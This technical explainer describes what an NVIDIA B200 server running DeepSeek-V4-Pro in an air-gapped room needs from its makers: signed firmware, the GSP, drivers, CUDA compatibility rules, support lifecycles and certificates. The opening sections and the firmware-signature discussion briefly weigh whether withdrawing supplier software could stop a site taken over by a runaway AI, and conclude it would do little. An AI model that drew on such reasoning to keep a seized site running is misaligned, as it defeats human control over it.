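# What AI accelerators need from their makers to keep running: firmware, drivers, fabric software, licences and telemetry

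## What software stands between an AI accelerator and a running model?

An AI accelerator is a chip designed to do the arithmetic of AI models, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA; AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei make other accelerators. After the power comes on, a dozen or more programs have to run in the right order before a language model can produce a word. Some are stored in memory inside the chips and others on the server's disk. Outsiders can rewrite a few of these programs, but several can come only from the chip's maker.

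Two groups care how strong this dependence is, and they hope for opposite answers. Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep computers in air-gapped rooms, which have no outside network connection, and they want AI systems there to keep working through a war, an embargo or a supplier's bankruptcy. People who worry about AI systems escaping human control ask whether withdrawing suppliers' software and services could stop a site that such a system had taken over. The easier it is for an army to do without its supplier, the less a supplier can do to stop such a site.

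### The reference machine

The details vary from machine to machine, so this section uses the example of a server with NVIDIA's HGX B200 board, running an open-weight model in an air-gapped room. Anyone may download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. HGX is NVIDIA's name for the GPU boards it sells to server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, which build the rest of the machine. NVIDIA also sells its own complete server, the DGX B200, with the same set of eight GPUs.

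The board carries eight GPUs and two switch chips called NVSwitches. Each GPU has nine fast links, or NVLinks, to each switch, according to NVIDIA's guide to Fabric Manager, the program that configures them. Together the GPUs have 1.43 terabytes of memory, according to *NVIDIA HGX B200*, a benchmarking guide from the cloud provider Vultr.

The model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them to produce each token (a word or a piece of one). NVIDIA's deployment recipe, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, fits a compressed version of about 865 gigabytes into a single eight-GPU B200 server. One B200 holds roughly 179 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill nearly five GPUs, which makes the links between the chips as important as the chips themselves.

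### From power-on to the first word

When someone plugs in the server, the first program to start runs on the baseboard management controller (BMC). This small computer on the motherboard is separate from the GPUs and main processors. It controls the power, monitors temperatures and fans, and lets an administrator work on the server from another machine. Its program is firmware, meaning software for small processors below the level of the operating system. The server's maker supplies this firmware, which is stored in flash memory on the motherboard.

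The GPU board has its own management controller, which runs firmware from NVIDIA, and the server's controller can install new firmware on that board. According to Dell's *PowerEdge* support note on the earlier HGX H100, such an update fails if the server is off, because Dell's controller lists the GPU board only while the power is on.

These two controllers hold a small part of the machine's firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists more than twenty components with their own firmware versions. Six belong to the GPU board: the GPUs' start-up firmware (the VBIOS), the NVSwitches, the board's management controller, a "root of trust" chip that checks other firmware, a programmable logic chip, and a signal repeater from Astera Labs. The rest of the server includes power supplies from Delta or LiteOn, switches from Broadcom, network cards from Intel, and disks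 from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. The site needs nothing from these companies as long as the firmware already installed in each part works.

The GPUs start without help from the main processors. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, every Blackwell GPU (the B200's generation) contains a security processor that starts as soon as the GPU has power. Its first program is in read-only memory inside the chip, so nobody at the site can change or lose it. No other firmware on the GPU may run until this processor has finished its work.

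Meanwhile, the main processors load Linux from the disk, and Linux loads the NVIDIA driver, which it uses to control the GPUs. The driver sends the security processor a cryptographic signature and the location of firmware in the server's memory. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which verifies and loads another program for the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor that initialises and manages the GPU.

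The GSP's firmware comes with the driver. According to the *GSP Firmware* chapter of NVIDIA's driver manual, it is stored as ordinary files on the server's disk, in a folder with the driver's version number in its name. The GPU therefore depends at every start on files that only NVIDIA can produce and that the site has to keep safe.

On some older GPUs, an administrator can turn off the GSP and the driver does the same work on the main processors. The B200 does not have this option. NVIDIA supports Blackwell only through the "open" version of the driver's kernel modules, the parts that run inside Linux, and NVIDIA explains in the notes to an earlier release that the open modules depend on the GSP.

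NVIDIA publishes the source code of these open kernel modules, and a site may read, alter and rebuild them. The site still depends on NVIDIA for prebuilt GSP firmware and libraries that run outside the kernel, and the versions of all three must match.

Once the driver is running, two more NVIDIA programs connect the eight GPUs so that they work as one machine. On the B200, the NVLink Subnet Manager, which NVIDIA adapted from its network switches, fills in the NVSwitches' routing tables. Fabric Manager sets up the GPU-side routing and the links themselves. Both programs are on the server's disk and exchange messages through a local file. The start-up script in NVIDIA's guide contacts no outside computer. It looks for the chip that gives access to the switches, starts the Subnet Manager, waits five seconds and starts Fabric Manager.

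NVIDIA preinstalls Fabric Manager on its own DGX servers. On an HGX machine, the administrator has to download and install the packages from NVIDIA's online repository, a step that is easy to overlook when gathering software for a room with no network. Fabric Manager also compares its version with the driver's every time it starts, and exits if the two are incompatible.

AI programs use the GPUs through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. It consists largely of libraries of ready-made routines, such as those for multiplying matrices or moving data between GPUs. NVIDIA distributes most of these libraries only in compiled form. They usually come in a container, which bundles a program with the libraries it needs. Red Hat sells AI software to sites with no internet access, and its *Mirroring the required images for model inference* gives the commands for copying such a container into a "mirror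 registry", a store of containers inside the site.

The container also holds the last layer, the serving software, which loads the model and answers requests. Here it is vLLM, an open-source program that anyone may read, repair and rebuild. The model's weights must also be on local storage. Red Hat's *Inference serving the model in the disconnected environment* describes how staff can either bring the model in as a container through the same mirror, or download its files from Hugging Face, the website where developers publish models, and carry them in.

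A thread on vLLM's forum, *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment*, also describes a setting that keeps vLLM from looking online, and warns that vLLM does not always download every file it needs. Anyone who discovers inside the airgapped room that a small configuration file is missing has to go back out for it. By default, vLLM also reports anonymous usage data to its developers, and vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* lists the settings that turn this off.

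One command then starts vLLM on the model's folder and splits the model across eight GPUs. The first launch can take up to 90 minutes, according to the estimate in NVIDIA's recipe, while the weights load and vLLM prepares sequences of GPU operations for later reuse. When someone sends the recipe's test prompt, "Hello!", vLLM turns the text into tokens. Each GPU does the arithmetic for its own share of the weights, and the GPUs combine their partial results over the NVLinks, at up to 1.8 terabytes per second between any two GPUs, according to Vultr. vLLM then picks a token and turns it into text. The first word is normally part of the model's reasoning, which it writes out before the answer.

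### What the site needs from outside

As the manuals describe it, no step in that sequence requires a connection to NVIDIA or anyone else. But the site needed a lot beforehand, and may need more later.

A **one-time need** is anything the site has to obtain only once, provided it keeps a good copy. The driver, the Fabric Manager packages, the vLLM container and the model weights are all one-time needs. NVIDIA estimates that downloading the weights takes between an hour and a half and three hours, and a site with a backup never has to download them again.

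A **recurring need** is something the site must keep renewing. The standard example is the licence for vGPU, NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU among several virtual machines. A licence server issues this licence only for a set time. The reference machine runs its model directly on the hardware, without vGPU, so it doesn't need this licence.

A **repair need** arises only when something breaks or changes. Lenovo warns in its instructions for replacing a B200 board that the new part might need a firmware or driver update. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* explains that the packages for that system come from NVIDIA's support portal. A site that has lost contact with NVIDIA can install only the packages it has already downloaded.

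Firmware can also fail by itself. In a post on NVIDIA's forum, *How to reflash bricked RTX PRO 6000*, the owner of a Blackwell workstation card reports that NVIDIA's management tool, nvidia-smi, stopped listing the card after a software hang. Power cycling the machine and reinstalling the driver did not fix this, and the owner suspected a corrupted VBIOS. This is one user's diagnosis of a different product, so it does not show how often B200s fail this way.

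Updates can cause as much trouble as faults. DeepSeek has since replaced the preview of its model with an official release, which requires at least vLLM 0.25.0, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* page. The preview needed only 0.20.0. A site that wants the better model has to bring in about 893 gigabytes of new weights and probably a new container too.

### What can happen after a cut-off

Suppose the suppliers disappear overnight. An installation **keeps running** if it still does the same work at the same speed. It **degrades** if it still works but loses something, such as speed, capacity, reliability or protection against newly discovered security holes. It **stops** if it can no longer run the model.

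The reference machine keeps running on the first morning because every program it uses is already stored in a chip or on a local disk. If that disk failed and the staff had no second copy of the GSP firmware, the machine would stop, because even undamaged GPUs could not finish starting without that firmware.

The B200 provides an example of degradation. Google Cloud, which rents out B200 servers, warns customers of two firmware faults that can interrupt work on virtual machines that have been up for more than 65 days, and recommends resetting the GPUs at least once every 60 days. NVIDIA's 26.03.1 firmware for the DGX B200 includes a fix for what looks like the same problem, a VBIOS fault that caused GPUs to hang after 60 or more days of uptime. A site that lost contact with NVIDIA before this release would have to keep resetting its GPUs every two months for as long as it used them. Its staff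 could do that without outside help, but each reset would interrupt the service.

Some failures go unnoticed until somebody restarts the machine, because many of the files in the chain matter only at start-up. Once the GSP's firmware and the model's weights are in the GPUs' memory, the server can keep producing text **until the next reboot**, even if the copies on disk are damaged or missing.

A careless update can have the same result. If an administrator installs a new driver without the matching Fabric Manager, everything keeps working while the old driver is in memory, but the version check fails at the next start. In a connected data centre, an administrator can download the missing package and fix the problem in an hour, but the package can't be downloaded in the air-gapped room.

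Operators cannot protect themselves for long by never restarting. Power fails, firmware updates take effect only after a restart (for some parts, only after someone has pulled out the power cords), and on a B200 without the fix, the reset every two months sends the GPUs back through their start-up sequence.

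## Why can only the maker write the firmware?

Each time a B200 server restarts, its GPUs check that their firmware comes from NVIDIA before they run it. They do this with a **digital signature**, a number that the maker computes from the firmware file and a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a second, public key, but the public key can't make new signatures. A site can therefore copy NVIDIA's firmware, but the GPU won't run it if anyone changes a single byte.

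### How a GPU checks a signature

Before NVIDIA releases a firmware file, it runs the file through a hash function. This turns a file of any length into a short number, called a hash, that changes completely if the file changes even slightly. For Blackwell and the previous generation, Hopper (which includes the H100), the hash is 384 bits long. According to the Linux kernel documentation, NVIDIA signs the hash with a 3,072-bit key, using a method called RSA.

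NVIDIA signs the file's hash, h, with a private key, which is a number d. The public key is a pair of numbers, n and e. Leaving out some padding, the signature is s = h^d mod n, the remainder after dividing h^d by n. The GPU computes s^e mod n and compares the result with the hash of the file it received. If the two match, whoever signed the file knew d. To work out d from the public key, a forger would have to split n into its prime factors, and nobody has publicly done that for a number anywhere near 3,072 bits long.

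On a B200, the check runs in stages, and each stage has to succeed before the next program can start:

1. The external root of trust, a small security chip separate from the GPU, starts first. It reads the firmware of the GPU's security processor from flash memory and checks it.
2. The security processor runs the start-up program in its read-only memory, which checks the same firmware again.
3. Linux loads the NVIDIA driver. The driver waits until the security processor is ready, then sends it the memory address of a small loader program, with the loader's hash, signature and public key.
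4. The security processor checks the loader and starts it.
5. The loader checks the firmware of the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU, and starts it.

The description of the first two stages comes from answers about the H100 in a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* NVIDIA's parts list for the B200 includes the same kind of external chip. An independent security study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), identifies the H100's chip as Microchip's CEC1736. The study also found that some of the later handovers between processors happen inside the GPU, where outsiders can't observe them, so they can't confirm NVIDIA's whole account.

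In stage 3, the public key arrives with the firmware. If the chip accepted any key it received, it would also accept a forger's, so the security processor needs a permanent way to recognise NVIDIA's key. The kernel documentation doesn't describe how the processor recognises it. Chip makers usually burn a fingerprint of the genuine key into the chip during manufacture, where nobody can change it later.

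Editing the firmware after the check doesn't work either. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks changes to it until the next reset (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

Older GPUs need more steps to reach the same result. On Ampere, the generation of the A100, the checking program is in the card's VBIOS, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. The driver has to extract that program and guide several processors through their own checks. Hopper replaced most of this with a single message to the security processor.

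An outsider could still get past these checks by stealing NVIDIA's private key or finding a bug in the checking code, but a site can't plan on either.

### The check needs no network

None of the five stages uses a network. The firmware, its hash, its signature and the public key are all inside the server, and the security processor replies only to the driver. Nertney and Mandakolathur treat attestation, in which a chip proves to someone else its identity and what firmware it is running, as an extra step after start-up. NVIDIA's white paper doesn't explicitly say that a GPU can start offline, but nothing in the process it describes would require a connection.

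The check doesn't seem to depend on the date either. RSA arithmetic gives the same result whenever it is run. A maker could add an expiry date to its signatures, but neither the white paper nor the kernel documentation mentions one for GPU firmware.

A site that loses contact with NVIDIA can therefore keep using its stored copy of the firmware at every restart for as long as the hardware lasts. If NVIDIA cut off a runaway AI's site, signatures would do little to stop the AI, because the site would lose access only to future versions.

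But the site can't repair or improve the firmware it has. Even if its engineers had traced the VBIOS fault that hangs B200s after 60 days, they couldn't have installed their own fix. They also couldn't remove an operating licence if NVIDIA built one into a later version.

The signatures cover firmware only. A GPU will run any CUDA program that a customer writes and any model the customer loads, without NVIDIA's approval.

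### The GSP and the driver's missing half

NVIDIA introduced the GSP with its Turing generation, sold to consumers as the GeForce RTX 20 series. According to the NVIDIA driver manual, the driver uses the GSP by default on that generation and every later one. Sites can turn the GSP off on some older GPUs, but they still depend on NVIDIA, because the code that takes over on the main processors is also closed NVIDIA code.

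NVIDIA's open kernel modules ignore the setting that switches off the GSP. In *rpcRmApiFree_GSP*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, Tianxiang described using the modules on a small ARM computer with a GTX 1650 card. They worked, and most of the CUDA sample programs passed, but the log contained errors about the GSP. Tianxiang changed the setting to zero, and nvidia-smi still reported that the GSP firmware was running. A reply explained that the setting works only with the proprietary modules.

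NVIDIA's driver is now one program split between the server's main processors and the GSP, according to an NVIDIA note reproduced in *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, an article on the Linux news site Phoronix. The open modules contain only the part for the main processors. Without the GSP, nothing would initialise the GPU or manage it afterwards.

A site that keeps the complete installer for its driver version has the matching GSP firmware as well.

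### What "open" covers

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia transitioning to open-source GPU kernel modules for Linux* dates the open modules to May 2022, when NVIDIA released a version for data-centre GPUs. They became the default on most systems from driver release 560. NVIDIA licenses them under MIT and GPLv2, which let anyone change and redistribute the code. The closed modules still exist for the Turing to Hopper generations, and NVIDIA builds both kinds from the same source.

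This is a real concession, but it covers one layer of the software:

| Part | Can outsiders read the source code? | Can outsiders change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open kernel modules | Yes | Yes, by editing and rebuilding them |
| GSP firmware | No | No, because the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature |
| GPU start-up firmware (VBIOS) | No | No, for the same reason |
| Libraries outside the kernel, including most of CUDA | No | Only by writing substitutes |

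A new version of Linux can break old kernel modules, but staff at an isolated site who have the source code can adapt and rebuild them without asking NVIDIA.

A site can also change some of the GPU's behaviour without modifying its firmware, by using stored settings that the security processor gives access to. The Linux kernel documentation calls these settings "knobs", and NVIDIA decides which ones exist. They include memory error correction, the configuration of the NVLinks and the mode for sharing a GPU among virtual machines.

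### What happened to Nouveau

Developers outside NVIDIA wrote Nouveau, an open-source driver for the company's GPUs that comes with Linux. Nouveau's history is the best available evidence of what capable programmers can do without the maker's signature.

A GPU starts at a low clock speed, and its driver has to raise the speed before the chip performs well. On the GeForce RTX 20 and 30 series, Nouveau could start the GPU without the GSP firmware but needed it to raise the clock speed, according to Phoronix. On the RTX 40 series, Nouveau needed the GSP firmware to work at all. Even without the GSP firmware, Nouveau relied on NVIDIA to some extent, since the public collection of Linux firmware already contained a few megabytes of other signed NVIDIA files.

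The change came with Linux 6.7. Nouveau's developers added support for the GSP, and NVIDIA contributed 62 megabytes of GSP firmware for the three consumer generations to the same public collection. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* describes the message queues that Nouveau now uses to send requests to the firmware. Nouveau's developers had written the rest of the kernel driver themselves, but the missing speed came from files that NVIDIA chose to publish.

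Nouveau still depends on NVIDIA, even though the firmware files are published. NVIDIA doesn't keep the interface between the GSP firmware and the driver stable, so each new driver version comes with revised firmware. Nouveau's developers wrote their code for the firmware from NVIDIA's release 535, and Phoronix expected them to need another set of files from NVIDIA to support newer hardware or features.

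Nouveau can't replace NVIDIA's driver in an AI server. In *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user asked whether Nouveau could support the company's closed software, including CUDA. NVIDIA replied that this wasn't currently possible, and described its help to Nouveau, some hardware documents and some code, as "pretty modest".

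Nova, a newer open driver that is also part of Linux, follows the same pattern. Hubbard (2026), writing from an NVIDIA address, submitted a change so that Nova skips a start-up wait on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which only older GPUs need. According to a comment in the code, these two generations start through the security processor instead, and other parts of Nova handle that process. Anyone can read and rewrite Nova's side of the exchange with that processor, but the loader and GSP firmware still need a valid signature.

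For a site preparing to be cut off, the most useful result of Nouveau's history may be the public firmware collection. Linux distributions copy it worldwide, so its files would survive the loss of NVIDIA's website. The 62-megabyte release that Phoronix described covered Turing, Ampere and Ada (the RTX 40 generation), so a B200 site can't count on it.

### Firmware outside the GPU

NVIDIA also controls much of the server's other firmware, including the firmware for the NVSwitches and, in a DGX B200, for NVIDIA's network cards. One of these cards, the BlueField-3, is a small computer with its own processors. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes how BlueField cards start from read-only code, check each program before running it, and stop or enter a special state if a check fails.

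Once a site has the files, it can install updates to all this without contacting NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *CEC and BMC Firmware Operations* gives commands for updating a BlueField card's management controller and root-of-trust chip from another machine through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers. The DGX B200 also accepts updates through Redfish.

Some of this firmware changes far more often than the rest. The motherboard's root-of-trust chips, programmable logic chips and Broadcom switches had the same firmware versions in the April 2025 release (NVIDIA, 2025) as in the July 2026 release, documented in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*. On the GPU board, only the signal repeater's firmware stayed the same. The other five components had new versions by March 2026 and newer ones in the July release, which included security fixes. The motherboard's management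 controller and start-up firmware (the BIOS) also had new versions in both later releases. A site that lost contact with NVIDIA would miss updates to both boards.

The server has a similar check, called Secure Boot, which its owner can switch off. When the main processors start, the motherboard compares the signature on the operating system's first program with stored certificates, and stops the startup if none match. One Dell support note recommends switching Secure Boot off because it had blocked an installer's access to the hardware, causing an update to the root-of-trust chips of H100 GPUs in a PowerEdge server to fail. NVIDIA's white paper and the kernel documentation describe no such switch for the GPU's check.

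### When a genuine copy is too old

A signature proves that a file came from the maker, but the maker's old files have genuine signatures too, so an attacker could replace good firmware with an older version that has a known security hole. Nertney and Mandakolathur list such "software rollback attacks" among the threats that NVIDIA's confidential computing mode has to resist.

The usual defence against reinstalling old firmware is a minimum version number that can only go up. The chip stores this number, often in fuses that cannot be restored once burned. Once an update raises it, the chip rejects any version below it, even one with a valid signature.

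NVIDIA's documents list several limits on returning to earlier firmware but don't explain how they work. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a customer who uses Secure AI, the company's confidential computing feature, can't go back from version 1.8.0 or later of the HGX Hopper firmware to 1.7.1 or earlier. On the DGX B200, a site that has installed the July 2026 release can't return the signal repeaters to an earlier release, even though the repeater's version number is the same in both. NVIDIA includes this in its list of known issues and calls it a design limitation.

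Upgrading can also require an intermediate version. The layout of the B200's VBIOS data changed between early and later versions, so updating directly from an early version to a later one may fail with a verification error. The administrator has to install a version from between the two first. Each complete B200 firmware archive contains a "transition package" for the GPU board, probably for this purpose, as the file is the same in the releases of April 2025, March 2026 and July 2026. Staff who keep only the newest package may be unable to install it on an old spare board.

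Rollback limits can make an update irreversible, though they don't disable firmware that is already installed and working. If an update is faulty, a connected data centre can ask NVIDIA for a newer one. An isolated site has only its stored files, and the old version may no longer install. The safest course is to try each update on one server and watch it for a while before updating the others. NVIDIA's B200 guide includes a procedure for forcing a downgrade, so some updates can be reversed, though evidently not for every component.

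### Repairing a failed update with local files

Installing firmware is risky. NVIDIA tells administrators to stop all GPU activity first and not to run even nvidia-smi, which can block the VBIOS update. Heavy work on the server during an update can leave a component unusable.

The update tool, nvfwupd, can run on the server or on any Linux machine at the site. It needs the firmware package, the address of the server's management controller, and a user name and password. On the B200, it updates the firmware on the whole GPU board at once, since NVIDIA doesn't allow updates to a single GPU's firmware. The update takes about eleven minutes from the previous release.

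If a GPU's firmware is damaged, the board may still be able to rewrite it. According to the forum answers on the H100, the external root of trust controls both the flash memory and updates to it, so the process shouldn't depend on a healthy GPU. The flash may also hold a spare copy. The blogger mandoog's notes on updating an H100 server include a step that reads "BackgroundCopyStatus" from the root of trust. The name suggests that the chip keeps a second image and refreshes it after an update, but one field name in a personal blog is weak evidence.

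These repairs all depend on the parts that write and check the firmware. If one of those parts fails, the site may need new hardware. In *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, the owner of a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop AI computer, describes a GPU that stopped working after a large model overfilled the memory and forced a hard power-off. Afterwards, the GSP's secure start-up timed out every time. Reloading the driver and leaving the machine unplugged for more than ten minutes did not help. The owner had found an earlier case with the same error, in which NVIDIA's system recovery also failed and the machine had to go back for replacement.

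The Spark is a different product from the B200, and two user reports are too few to show how common such failures are. An isolated site should still keep spare GPU boards as well as firmware files, because it has nowhere to send a broken board.

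## How long can a frozen software stack keep working?

A site that changes nothing on its B200 server will not run into a version conflict. The start-up checks compare one stored file with another, and no compatibility rule in NVIDIA's documents depends on the date, so versions that were compatible at the cut-off will still be compatible ten years later.

A site with a frozen stack can still come under pressure to update it. Staff may want a newer model. Some certificates expire and some faults appear after a fixed time, even if nobody has touched the machine. People outside the site keep finding errors and security holes in software it still runs.

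### How old a driver can be

The container holds libraries from one version of the CUDA Toolkit, the compilers and libraries that programmers use to build GPU applications. The driver supports CUDA up to a certain version, which may differ from the container's version. NVIDIA has separate compatibility rules for drivers that are newer than the application and drivers that are older.

Under **backward compatibility**, applications built with an older toolkit keep working on later drivers, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.1* (2025). A site can therefore update its driver and keep its old containers. A cut-off site is more likely to need to run a new container on an old driver.

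**Minor version compatibility** solves part of that problem. Since CUDA 11, an application built with any release of a major version (13.0 and 13.5 are both releases of CUDA 13) can run on any driver that meets the minimum for that version. NVIDIA's *Minor Version Compatibility* lists the minimum as driver 450 for CUDA 11, 525 for CUDA 12 and 580 for CUDA 13. If the driver is too old, the application fails with an initialisation error as soon as it looks for a GPU.

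Meeting the minimum driver version isn't always enough. Some new features need support from both the toolkit and the driver, and a program that uses such a feature on an older driver gets an error. Programs can also fail if they use PTX, a half-compiled form of GPU code that the driver translates for the particular GPU when the program loads. An older driver can't translate PTX from a newer toolkit.

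NVIDIA's *Forward Compatibility* describes a package that lets an older driver run applications built with a newer major version of CUDA. The package supplies newer versions of the driver's CUDA libraries, which run outside the Linux kernel, but leaves the kernel modules and their matching GSP firmware unchanged. NVIDIA normally requires the libraries and kernel modules to match, but makes an exception here. The package has its own PTX translator, which removes the limit on PTX, but features that need newer kernel modules still won't work.

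The package suits a closed site because it is a few files in a folder, plus a setting that points programs to them. Staff can also extract the same files from an ordinary driver installer. NVIDIA supports the package on data-centre GPUs, its small Jetson computers and a few RTX cards, so a site can't assume it will work on every workstation.

Each package works only on certain driver branches. A branch is a series of releases with the same first number, so driver 580.65.06 belongs to R580. NVIDIA's package for CUDA 13.4 works on R535, R570, R580 and R590, but the one for CUDA 13.5 works only on R535 and R580 of those four. NVIDIA was still publishing R570 drivers for the B200 in January 2026, according to its *Version 570.211.01(Linux)* (2026). A site that froze its server on that driver can use CUDA versions only up to 13.4, whereas R580 would also let it use 13.5.

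### What changes when support ends

NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle* divides the branches into types. New feature branches come out about every quarter, for customers who want to try new functions early, and NVIDIA promises no fixed period of support. Production branches appear twice a year and get a year of quarterly fixes. Long-term support branches get three years, with fixes "on a reasonable effort basis". The dates for the current branches come from NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions*:

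| Branch | Type | End of support |
|---|---|---|
| R535 | Long-term | June 2026 |
| R610 | New feature | August 2026 |
| R595 | Production | March 2027 |
| R580 | Long-term | June 2028 |

The community-run site endoflife.date gives August 2028 for R580 and lists a release from October 2026 as its latest.

After these dates NVIDIA stops publishing fixes, but the drivers already installed keep working. Nothing in NVIDIA's description of the lifecycle suggests that a driver checks the date. Support for R535 ended in June 2026, but NVIDIA still lists it as a valid base for the CUDA 13.5 package, which comes from a driver branch about three years newer.

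Customers of the cloud provider Crusoe seem to have had a driver stop working because of its age. According to Crusoe's *B200 VM Unreachable After Reboot Due to Unsupported Ubuntu 22.04 Driver Stack*, when a customer restarts a virtual machine with an R570 driver, the software for its fast network cards fails to start and the machine never gets a network address. It is still running, but nobody can reach it. Moving to an image with an R580 driver fixes the problem.

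The customers' software had not changed. According to Crusoe, nobody had qualified the R570 series for the current version of the host environment, the layer of software beneath the virtual machines that Crusoe manages. The old driver probably failed because the host environment had changed. An isolated site controls both layers and can freeze them together. The fault appeared only at a restart, so a site that does update its hosts should restart a test machine before it updates the others.

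### Running a 2028 model on a 2026 machine

Suppose the reference machine has an R580 driver and everything else it needed to run DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026. In November 2028, its staff want to run a new open-weight model, and they can carry in files that anyone can download.

The staff need the new model's weights, which have to fit in the server's GPU memory. The compressed DeepSeek model takes up about 60% of that memory, so a model twice its size would not fit. No update can fix this, so the staff would need a more heavily compressed version of the model or a second server.

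To run a new model, staff almost certainly need a newer version of vLLM, because developers have to add code for each new model design. Even the step from DeepSeek's preview to its official release required one. The new vLLM comes in a container that includes newer CUDA libraries, so staff don't have to update the toolkit separately. The container also includes most of the Linux system and uses only the server's kernel. NVIDIA's decision to drop support for Ubuntu 20.04 in CUDA 13.1 therefore mainly affects people who install the toolkit directly on the server.

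Whether the driver needs attention depends on the container's major CUDA version. NVIDIA released CUDA 12 in December 2022 and CUDA 13 in August 2025. A similar gap would put CUDA 14 in the spring of 2028, and NVIDIA already lists some old data types that it plans to remove in CUDA 14.0. A container from November 2028 could therefore use CUDA 13 or CUDA 14.

Software that uses CUDA 13 should run on the R580 driver without further work, unless it needs a feature or PTX version newer than the driver supports. For software that uses CUDA 14, the staff need a forward compatibility package, and NVIDIA has to have made one that works on R580. Its treatment of R535 suggests it may have, since R580 will have been out of support for only a few months. The staff would still have to get the package from NVIDIA or from someone who has a copy.

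Skilled staff at a cut-off site could also use a stored CUDA 13 toolkit to rebuild vLLM and PyTorch, the open-source machine-learning library that vLLM uses, for as long as the source code supports CUDA 13.

| Layer | Does it have to change? |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes |
| vLLM | Almost certainly |
| CUDA libraries in the container | Yes, but they come with vLLM |
| The driver's CUDA libraries | Only if the container uses CUDA 14, newer PTX or certain new features |
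| Kernel modules, GSP firmware and Fabric Manager | Only if a feature needs newer kernel modules, or if the site needs a forward compatibility package and none works on R580 |
| GPU and switch firmware | Only if a new driver requires it |
| Linux on the server | Probably not |

The staff should avoid replacing the whole driver if possible, because a new driver can force other changes. The January 2026 release of R570 fails to start on some Hopper GPUs with an older VBIOS, so NVIDIA tells customers to update the firmware first. According to NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)*, an R595 release works only with version 4.3 or later of Data Center GPU Manager, the company's monitoring tool. Fabric Manager also has to match the driver.

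New toolkits eventually stop supporting old chips. NVIDIA calls this a normal process, in which it first stops adding features for an old generation, then marks it for removal and finally drops it. CUDA 13.0 dropped Maxwell, Pascal and Volta, whose V100 launched in 2017. If NVIDIA supports Blackwell for as long as Volta, new toolkits will stop supporting the B200 in the early 2030s.

Even that wouldn't affect software that already runs on the chip. Programmers can still build applications for a V100 with CUDA 12. A B200 site that keeps a CUDA 13 toolkit could do the same, but it would have to adapt software for new models itself, because fewer outside developers would be testing their code on its chips.

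### The fault that takes two months to appear

Counters inside the machine cause some failures. Google Cloud advises resetting B200 GPUs every 60 days because of such failures, and users have also reported that nvidia-smi hangs after about 66 days of uptime.

NVIDIA explains the cause in its firmware notes for the DGX B300, a server with a newer version of the Blackwell GPU. A small program in each GPU manages the NVLinks and counts the total time spent processing NVLink messages. After roughly 60 days, a bug in this code disrupts work scheduling, and the GPU driver hangs. The bug is in the VBIOS, and firmware version 1.4.30 fixes it on the B300.

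The B200's fix came in the 26.03.1 firmware. NVIDIA's notes for that release describe the same symptoms, including error 150 in the kernel log, so this is very probably the same bug. R580 and later drivers log that error number, while older drivers can hang without logging it, so changing the driver should change only what appears in the log.

Another explanation for the 66 days blames the driver's clock. Linux counts time in ticks. If the counter had 32 bits and the kernel added 750 ticks a second, it would return to zero after

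2^32 ÷ (750 × 86,400) ≈ 66.3 days,

and the driver would think that time had jumped backwards. The match is striking but probably a coincidence. On 64-bit Linux, which every B200 server uses, this counter has 64 bits and would take hundreds of millions of years to run out. Standard Linux kernels don't use 750 ticks a second either.

If the fault were in the open kernel modules, an isolated site's engineers could edit the code and rebuild it. They couldn't do the same for a fault in the VBIOS, which only NVIDIA can sign.

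A site could easily miss this kind of fault while testing. If the staff tested the software for a month, found no problems and then froze it, the first hang would come a month later, perhaps after the cut-off. They can't rule out a similar bug that takes a year to appear. Regular resets are an easy precaution against such faults, including unknown ones, provided the staff keep good copies of every file the GPUs need to start.

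### Certificates that expire

A digital certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular organisation, and it usually has an expiry date. Nothing in the GPU's own start-up check seems to expire, but other parts of a server and its network use certificates that do expire.

Most motherboards come with certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 for **Secure Boot**, the motherboard's check on the operating system. Linux distributions use one of them too, because Microsoft signs shim, the small program that starts Linux. Two of the certificates expired in June 2026 and a third in October 2026.

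Servers that started before those dates should still start after them, because motherboard firmware generally ignores a certificate's expiry date when it checks a signature. But Microsoft has replaced the old certificates with a set from 2023, so a Linux installer from 2028 may contain a shim with only the new signature. A motherboard that has only the 2011 certificates would reject that shim.

A site can prepare by adding the 2023 certificates, either through a firmware update from the server's maker or by hand in the motherboard's settings. If it doesn't do this in time, the owner can switch off Secure Boot, though this makes the server somewhat less secure.

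Graphics cards can also contain a small program that the motherboard runs at start-up, for example to show a picture before the operating system loads. Secure Boot checks this program too. An old card keeps working as long as the motherboard still trusts the 2011 certificates, but a replacement card with only a 2023 signature may not work fully in an old server. This matters less for a B200, which has no screen to drive. The Linux kernel documentation also describes no role for Microsoft's certificates in the GPU's own start-up check.

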